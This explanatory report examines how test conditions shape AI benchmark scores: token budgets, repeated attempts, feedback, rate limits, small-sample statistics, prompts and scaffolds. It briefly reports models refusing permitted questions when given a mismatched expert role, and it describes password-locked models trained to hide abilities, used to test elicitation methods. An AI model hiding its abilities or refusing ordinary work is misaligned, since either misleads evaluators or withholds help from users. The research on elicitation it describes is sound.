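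The practical limit may have been lower still. The prompt required models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that wrote the list once while reasoning and again in its answer would need 81,900 tokens for 12 disks, but with eight disks it could write the list 25 times and stay under the token limit.

### Lawsen's objections

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse was largely caused by the test. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment's clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had scored every answer to these cases as a failure.

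Lawsen objected that the Tower of Hanoi scoring treated an abbreviated list of moves as a failure to reason. In someone else's replication, a model had written the start of a solution and said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked four models to write a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out the full list would have taken about 328,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

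The comment also disputes that the number of moves measures a puzzle's difficulty. Each step in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, but in Blocks World the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one. The checking program would have accepted any valid solution, but the models were not told this.

### Errors and replies

Lawsen's comment had serious errors of its own. An earlier version assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. The output would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models had collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't work this way. The earlier version also gave five tokens per move in the text but used ten in its formulas. In the corrected version, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and acknowledges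 that most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen's revised explanation is that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

That explanation doesn't fit the failures. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues note that the first wrong move usually comes early. With eight disks it came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks usually within the first 100 of 1,023. A model that cuts its answer short leaves a correct but incomplete list, while these lists contained mistakes.

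Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random slips, which become more likely as a list gets longer, caused the collapse. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the team ran R1 with the randomness switched off. It failed completely at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of puzzles at that size and collapsed at nine, so random choice was not the main problem.

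In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues drop the cases with more than 12 disks and those with six or more pairs. They explain the second change by saying that the larger crossings need a boat for four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure", but they don't plainly admit that the original cases were impossible. As for programs and other tools, they reply that they wanted to test step-by-step reasoning, as a teacher might set integrals to be done by hand, and that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. The point about training data is a fair answer to the 15-disk result, since a model could recall a famous program without working anything out.

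### Later retests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without end.

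River Crossing results were very different when the test included only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are long but require no search, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of moves solve them. The model also had little trouble with small puzzles that used a boat for two. Shojaee and colleagues had found failures on such puzzles with only three pairs, so their result doesn't hold for reasoning models in general.

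Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested the output limit directly by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks. No answer reached the limit, but success still fell to nearly zero. They then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time with a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Success collapsed at even fewer disks, as the models fell into loops. The comparison is rough because Su and colleagues ran each puzzle only once per model and didn't test R1 with the tool.

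Neither retest shows exactly what goes wrong while the model is solving a puzzle. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write the new position after every move in the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, so a grader can distinguish a bad choice of move from a mistake in tracking the pieces.

Only a fairly narrow part of Apple's claim remains valid. Several models from 2025, writing out every move of the Tower of Hanoi without running code, broke down at around eight disks with most of their output limit unused, so truncation can't explain the failure. The results for more than 12 disks and for six or more pairs were artefacts of the test, and supporting the broader claim about barriers to reasoning would require more than one puzzle on which the models reliably collapse. Both retests used 2025 models, so they can't show whether models from late 2026 still break down at around eight disks.

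## How much do token budgets, repeated attempts and rate limits change a score?

When a model works in many steps, running code and reading the results before it answers, testers usually limit the tokens in the whole run as well as in each reply. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, allows one million tokens for each problem in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message, and one that submits nothing scores zero. Input counts as well as output, so a model that rereads a long conversation at every step can reach the limit after fairly little new work.

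A zero may therefore mean that the model couldn't solve the problem or that it ran out of budget. To find out how much this matters, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models a much larger budget than usual in the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models were tested on all seven.

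On the five main benchmarks, each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part of the conversation with the model's own summary, so the run could continue beyond the context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each answer, it received a message saying it could refine that answer or try something different.

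Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of the runs the software reported whether the model's answer was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. A second model ended the run if the first kept submitting essentially the same answer.

### The success curve

For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The success curve is then

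S(t) = (runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs)

Suppose a model makes five runs at a task. Three succeed, after 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens, and two never do. The success rate is then 20% with a budget of one million tokens, 40% with five million and 60% with ten million. A tester who capped each run at one million tokens would report 20% and might conclude that the model usually fails. For HealthBench, which gives partial marks, each run counts as zero until it reaches its highest score, and it keeps that score at all larger budgets.

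The curve can't fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier correct one. If it is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out. The method also takes small-budget scores from long runs, which assumes that a model works the same way under a tight token cap. A model told that it has few tokens left might hurry or give its best guess.

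### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared their budgets with those that other testers typically use. Where published limits varied, they used the highest. In the table below, the figures after ± show how much the gain varied between models. The last column is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, which is roughly the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

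| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Large budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64K | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
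| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16K | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The token budget on TerminalBench rose by only 37%, which may be why the extra tokens seem to add almost nothing. All six models were still improving at ten million tokens. TerminalBench's leaderboard limits time instead of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated that its limits correspond to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. According to AISI, raising the budget from one to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A tester with a small budget could therefore lose much more than 1.3 points.

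HealthBench is a clearer example of a test where longer runs don't help. Every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the budget was raised 625-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when the model gets weak feedback or none.

The two gains of about 12 points are uncertain. The variation between models is nearly as large as the average gain, so some models gained a lot and others very little. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain means solving 1.4 more tasks. The newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold, and a different one might have made better or worse use of the tokens.

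Other work found that more computation can be wasted or even harmful. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) assigned to improve other models through further training. Extra tokens helped on easier goals, mostly early on. On harder goals, the agents used them to refine a strategy they had already chosen, even when the task required a different one. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) notes that in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. A success curve misses cases where a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it, because the curve still counts the task as solved.

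### Newer models and larger budgets

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving. But on HealthBench, release date made almost no difference to the final score.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to see where the improvement came from. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it, which excludes a single lucky success. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks analysed, and solved those tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench. The newer models used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six.

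Token budgets have a large effect on cybersecurity scores. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On shorter tasks, AISI estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million.

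Small token budgets can make progress look slower. Among models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed cap affects them first, and newer models improve most on these tasks. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

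### Is feedback on each answer realistic?

Someone who asks a hard question usually can't tell the model whether each answer is right, because they don't know the answer themselves. A test that provides this feedback and allows repeated attempts may therefore measure performance that few users will see.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models answered short questions without tools. With feedback, further submissions added 25.2 points to the success rate of the first answer. Without it, they added 9.3. The study's other figures imply roughly these success rates:

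| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The first answer is correct | 24% |
| Any answer is correct, without feedback | 33% |
| Any answer is correct, with feedback | 50% |

The 11.9-point gain in the earlier table is the difference between a small and a large budget, averaged over runs with and without feedback. It overlaps with the gains from resubmission because models spent much of the larger budget on further answers, so adding the figures together would count the same successes twice.

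Even 9.3 points is more than a user would gain, because the grader gives credit if any answer in the run is correct, while a user has to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

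The objection is much weaker outside Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, the larger budget added 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. It had a statistically significant but small effect on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

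Feedback is normal in some kinds of work. Programmers run their code against tests, mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof, and someone breaking into a system quickly finds out whether an attempt worked. For a government concerned about cyberattacks, the score with feedback is probably more relevant, while a patient with a medical question should expect performance closer to the score for first answers.

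### What repeated attempts can add

Testers can also start again from scratch. If a model solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.1, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

A model that fails nine times out of ten is likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts, which is enough for someone who can recognise a correct result. At $10 per attempt, about the average cost of a long run in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each success would cost around $100. The extra attempts are of little help to someone who can't tell which result is correct, because typically nine of the ten are wrong.

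The formula applies to one task at a time, not to the average score on a benchmark. A model that averages 10% might have a 10% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve the same tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, more attempts would not raise its score.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's most computation-heavy option at the time, on 48 research-level problems. Each run solved six, or 12.5%. If the model had had an equal chance on every problem, two runs should together have solved about 11 different ones:

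48 × (1 − 0.875²) ≈ 11

Together, the two runs solved eight different problems, four of which were solved both times. One run used the web app and the other used the API, which if anything should have reduced the overlap.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only about three points, because each run needed many tokens to make progress. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

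HealthBench shows the largest gain, from 50% to 78%, but grading errors may account for part of it. A language model grades the answers, and each extra attempt gives it another chance to pass a bad one. McFadyen and colleagues compared the grader with two stronger models to check for this. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only about 0.05% of incorrect answers, which would add at most half a percentage point to the score over ten attempts.

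On HealthBench the grader was much noisier. It overrated about 17% of answers by more than 0.2 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and underrated a similar share by as much. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average. That holds for an average score but not for the best of ten, because picking the highest score tends to select answers the grader overrated. If the errors were independent, the grader would overrate at least one answer in ten by that much about 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so the true figure is lower, but the 28-point gain is still probably too high.

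### How costs and rate limits affect tests

A single long run may be affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average cyber run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The total cost rises quickly with the number of tasks, models and repeats. Hugging Face puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, with one run for each combination of model and task. Eight runs per combination would cost around $320,000.

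Many testers therefore run each task only once or a few times. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, each of 12 agents attempted each task once. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), a study of agents that look for software bugs, capped most experiments at $1,000 or 100 starting points, used one model and couldn't afford enough repeats for statistical confidence. Such tests can show that success is possible, but they are poor at measuring small differences. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimated that, on its programming task, detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and distinguishing agents that use the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

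Fewer runs make a score less certain but not necessarily lower. Failed requests lower a score if testers count them as wrong answers, as in the Amazon study of long PDFs. API providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time and return an error for requests over the limit. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI sent the same GPQA Diamond science questions to several open models through different providers. It retried failed requests up to three times and scored any that still failed as wrong.

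The Decoder reported that the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with two providers and below 40% with two others. If half the requests fail and count as wrong, a score of 80% drops to 40%.

Besides the failed requests, some providers sent back empty or truncated replies, and a few replies exceeded the ten-minute limit. For another model, GPT-OSS, one service never received the reasoning setting, so the model performed equally well at all three levels of effort. Epoch AI counted the errors as failures because it wanted to compare providers. For its public rankings, it normally resolves such errors before reporting a score, but someone with less time or money may publish the lower number.

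Refusals can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. In *FrontierCS 2*, Google's service refused to complete two runs of Gemini 4 Argon, and the benchmark counted both as failures. That rule makes sense for a customer who needs the work done, but the two refusals are weak evidence about whether the model could have done it.

Time limits can be easier to fix. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench raised its limit to eight hours for every task (McFadyen and colleagues had used an earlier version of the benchmark). The most capable models then rarely or never ran out of time, and most of the remaining errors were refusals or replies that exceeded the output limit. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes timed out. It used 21.6 billion tokens across all its runs, while the larger Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a tight token budget would have penalised the smaller model more.

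Readers often can't check whether a limit affected a result. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards that covered their benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, and more than half didn't give the number of runs per task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of tests for AI agents that control physical systems, reports a similar gap and adds that a published budget may cover only the successful run, not the abandoned ones.

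### Tests by hand

Some models have no API when they come out, so testers have to type or paste each question into an app. Epoch AI did this in 2025 with GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, describes how four people gave Deep Think 350 FrontierMath problems over several days. They copied each response and took a screenshot to prove that they had selected the right mode, and a colleague checked the screenshots. When the app didn't respond, they retried up to ten times, but nine problems never got a response.

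The team had asked for each answer as a short piece of Python code so that their usual software could grade it, but Deep Think sometimes gave the right answer without valid code. The team marked these answers as correct because the format was only for their own convenience. This added eight correct answers on the three easier tiers of the benchmark, raising the score from 26% to 29%, and one on the hardest tier, raising it from 8% to 10%.

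Sometimes an API is available but doesn't work well enough to test a model. In January 2026, Epoch AI's software kept timing out when it tried to test GPT-5.2 Pro, so the staff used the ChatGPT website instead. The model solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The previous best was 19%, and the published record would have stayed there if the staff had waited for a technical fix. These scores are now out of date, as the best result on a revised version of the tier is 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page.

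Testing by hand is a reasonable way to get one score for a new model, but it is too slow to repeat many times. It also makes the score depend more on the tester's choices, since a less patient tester might have given up after the first missing response.

### What a 20-question test can establish

People who test a model in a chat app often ask about 20 questions, because of usage limits or lack of time. Suppose the model gets 12 right, which is 60%. To estimate its success rate on all questions of this kind, the tester can use the Wilson interval. With n questions, an observed success rate q and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

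[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 questions, the results are:

| Correct answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–16% |
| 5 | 25% | 11–47% |
| 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| 16 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 20 | 100% | 84–100% |

The more familiar formula, q ± 1.96√(q(1 − q)/n), works badly for small tests. If the model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a range of 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions can't prove that the model never makes a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. In simulated 15-question tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a standard 95% interval contained the true success rate only 72% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it 96% of the time.

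A model that scores 12 out of 20 on multiple-choice questions with four options is almost certainly doing better than chance, because guessing would give 25%, which is well below the interval. But the interval extends below 50%, so we can't tell from this score whether the model would get most such questions right.

A 20-question test is also a poor basis for comparing two models. If their true success rates are 60% and 80%, the weaker model will tie or win about one time in ten. With 200 questions, a score of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval of 53–67%, which may still be too wide to detect small differences. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, one model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

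The interval accounts for chance variation if the questions are a fair sample of the kind the tester cares about, but it doesn't account for a faulty test. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions, but five of the 20 requests time out and the tester marks them wrong. On average, the model would get 12 of the other 15 right, for a score of 60% and an interval of 39–78%, which excludes the true rate. Leaving out the timeouts would give the correct 80% if they happened at random, but would make the model look better than it is if the hardest questions timed out. The tester should therefore repeat those five questions with a longer time limit.

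## How much do prompts and tools change a score?

Even when every request goes through and the token budget is generous, a tester has to write a prompt and choose which tools to give the model. In 2022, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise a score from 18% to 79%. By 2025, a very similar sentence made little difference to reasoning models, but tools and extra computation could still change a score a lot.

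### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of prompting text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The ordinary method asked for the answer straight away. The other, called chain-of-thought prompting, started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to ask for a final answer.

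Kojima and colleagues tested both conditions with two prompts for the final answer. One specified the answer's form, such as a number, and the other read only "The answer is".

| Test | At once, form specified | Step by step, form specified | At once, "The answer is" | Step by step, "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% | 22.7% | 79.3% |
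| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8% | 91.4% | 53.8% | 87.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12.7% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% | 72.6% | 64.0% |

The gains in maths were large either way. But on StrategyQA, a gain of 42 points disappeared when the prompt ended in "The answer is", and on Coin Flip the gain fell from 79 points to 34. A score of 13% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the model probably often failed to answer yes or no at all. Some of the largest gains in the table therefore reflect a poor baseline prompt.

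The wording of the added sentence mattered less than whether it got the model to write out its working. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3% and "Let's think" 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score with no added sentence. Each step a model writes becomes part of its input, which gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. Smaller models gained little, apparently because the steps they wrote were poor.

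Written steps also help mainly with maths and logic problems. *To CoT or not to CoT?* reviewed over 100 papers and ran new tests on 14 models. It found large gains in those two areas and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, answering without written steps was almost as accurate unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

### Training compute as a common unit

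A gain of 30 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 5 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. They calculate this compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
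2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same amount but with the improvement added, such as a new tool or a better prompt.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, maths and dates it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train. Since 20C was not enough to reach p* without the tools, C′ must be larger than 20C:

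compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C > 20

Teaching Toolformer to use the tools cost only about 0.1% of its original training. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, but some of them made each answer much more expensive:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 | About the same |
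| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS, on programming | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a second model, on maths | More than 26 | 200 times |

Only the first of these needs almost no extra computation after training. The others partly replace training computation with computation when the model answers, so the gains in the table overlap with those from larger budgets.

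Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. The definition also assumes efficient training. If GPT-3's developers could have reached the same performance with less computation, a model without tools might have matched Toolformer with less than 20 times its computation. And a gain of 20 in arithmetic doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the computation, because a calculator doesn't help with most other tasks.

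### The developer's training and the tester's scaffold

METR (2024), the group formerly called ARC Evals, compared how much developers and outside testers can each improve the same model. It used 195 tasks in programming, computer administration, research and question answering. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 solved about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The June 2023 version solved 30%, a gain of 26 points before rounding. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a comparable gain.

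METR then spent considerable effort improving the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images, and had GPT-4 propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. It was apparently much easier to lower GPT-4's score with an unsuitable scaffold than to raise it with an elaborate one. An outsider who uses a public scaffold could therefore get a lower score without any sign that something is wrong.

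The comparison probably exaggerates the developer's share, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model. It may also understate what a determined outsider could add, because METR's only way to train GPT-4 further was through OpenAI's API, which allowed a limited kind of training.

### Which failures should testers fix?

The ARC Evals guidelines, which divide failures into spurious, real and in-between ones, explain how a tester can improve a scaffold without tuning it to the test. The tester first works on a separate set of practice tasks, trying to remove every important kind of failure. During the test itself, the tester may repair spurious failures, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success, but has to leave the real ones. The tester can either keep repairing in-between failures during the test or fix the main ones on the practice tasks and leave the rest.

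| Fix, even during the test | Leave, after an honest attempt in practice |
|---|---|
| The model does half the task and suggests that someone else finish it | The model loses track of its goal |
| It waits for approval from a user who isn't there | It can't use information from earlier in the conversation |
| It doesn't know today's date or how its tools work | It lacks a fact that only this task requires |
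| The software stops the run at the wrong token limit | It makes errors in mental arithmetic that it can't avoid doing |

ARC Evals suggests some signs that a model's behaviour, rather than a software bug, has caused a spurious failure. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and the model keeps erring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit that a little training might remove, whereas one that guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others probably can't judge difficulty.

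Testers who want a high score could label every failure spurious. ARC Evals therefore asks for a written reason for each failure, which an outsider can check against the record of the run. It also treats a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks as a warning that the improvements help only on the practice tasks.

Testers can also try their whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure the true score with the password, then see how much of that score they recover without it. *The Elicitation Game* uses models with hidden abilities in this way to compare prompting, further training and activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. A method that fails on such a model is clearly unreliable, but success is weaker evidence, because a deliberately hidden ability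 may be easier or harder to bring out than one the model just doesn't use.

### Popular tricks in 2025

By 2025, "think step by step" was standard advice, and people also recommended telling a model that it was an expert, offering it a tip or threatening it. Four reports from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this advice, mostly on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. The researchers asked each question 25 or 100 times with each prompt.

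*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. In five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average scores by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Among reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, and replies took 20–80% longer.

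Even the first group's gains overstate the benefit of asking a model to think step by step, because the comparison prompt forbade any explanation, and many of these models write out some reasoning when the prompt allows it. Thinking step by step also made some of them less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested giving a model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles didn't reliably improve accuracy on factual questions across six models, though Gemini 2.0 Flash gained modestly on one of two tests. When the expert's field didn't match the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 11 of 25 attempts, usually saying it lacked the expertise. A tester who assigns such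 a role and counts refusals as wrong answers could lower the score considerably without meaning to.

Threats and rewards did no better. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight messages, including the offer of a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy, and found no meaningful overall effect. A story about a mother with cancer raised one model's score on engineering questions by nearly 10 points. That model and another scored lower when the prompt contained a fake email threatening to shut them down, because they discussed the email instead of the question.

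Small changes in wording can still change the result on a single question. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer" with "I order you to answer". GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions differed by up to 60 points. Each wording did better on some questions, and the differences cancelled out over the whole set. Removing the instructions on how to format the answer did lower the overall score.

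The study of threats and tips also found swings of up to 36 points on single questions, but these are less convincing. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 attempts with the same prompt will differ by at least 36 points about 1.5% of the time. With 198 questions and eight messages, a few such swings could easily be luck. A difference of 60 points between two batches of 100 is much too large to be luck.

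Politeness hardly changes the average score over many questions. But when someone tries one question in one wording and posts the failure, a few different words might have reversed the result.

### Instructions that change the work

Some prompts still help because they change what the model does. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on 220 work tasks from 44 occupations, many of which required documents, slides or spreadsheets. Experts from each occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

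GPT-5 lost many of these comparisons because of bad formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The team then wrote a long prompt that told it to avoid unusual characters, convert each finished document into images, look at every page and fix what was wrong. GPT-5 could already inspect its work this way, but it had done so only 15% of the time. With the new prompt, it did so 97% of the time. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the share of comparisons that GPT-5 won rose by 5 percentage points.

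Patwardhan and colleagues attribute those 5 points to the prompt. But they also changed the scaffold, letting GPT-5 fetch material from the web and using a second copy to choose the best of four attempts, so the prompt may not account for all 5. Either way, the original failures fit ARC Evals' description of a spurious failure, since the model was submitting work without checking it.

In the same study, the team cut the task descriptions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the attached files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. People who type one-line requests into a chat app often leave out the same kind of detail.

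### Does wording matter less than it used to?

The results so far suggest that wording has lost much of its effect, while computation has not:

| Change | Models | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step", school maths | text-davinci-002 | +30 |
| "Think step by step", science questions | Five models without built-in reasoning | +4 to +14 |
| "Think step by step", science questions | Three reasoning models | −3 to +3 |
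| Expert role, factual questions | Six models | No reliable gain |
| Instructions to check the work, office tasks | GPT-5 | +5 |
| Minimal to maximal reasoning, long multiplication | GPT-5 | +84 |

The tests in the table differ, so it doesn't prove a trend. Step-by-step reasoning helps most in maths, but the Wharton researchers used science questions, only some of which require calculation. A proper comparison would use the same prompts and questions for models from each year.

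A better reason to believe the hypothesis is that the sentence from 2022 worked by getting the model to write out its steps, and developers have since trained models to do that without being asked. The sentence therefore has little left to add. The amount of reasoning is now controlled by a setting instead of a phrase in the prompt. When GPT-5 runs with minimal reasoning, it again fails at long multiplication, which suggests that the computation is still needed.

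Tools and context can also make a very large difference. As described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code to add very long numbers correctly, and search tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the longest PDFs from under 15% to 66%. Flattery and threats give the model nothing comparable. Wording still matters when it supplies a missing fact, specifies the form of the answer or tells the model to use a tool it wouldn't otherwise use.

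### Do evaluators' scaffolds lag behind commercial ones?

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, their scaffolds for programming. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds of its own, and some critics suspect that this makes its estimates too low. One, called ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. The other, Triframe, has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, other copies propose actions, and others rate those actions before any is taken.

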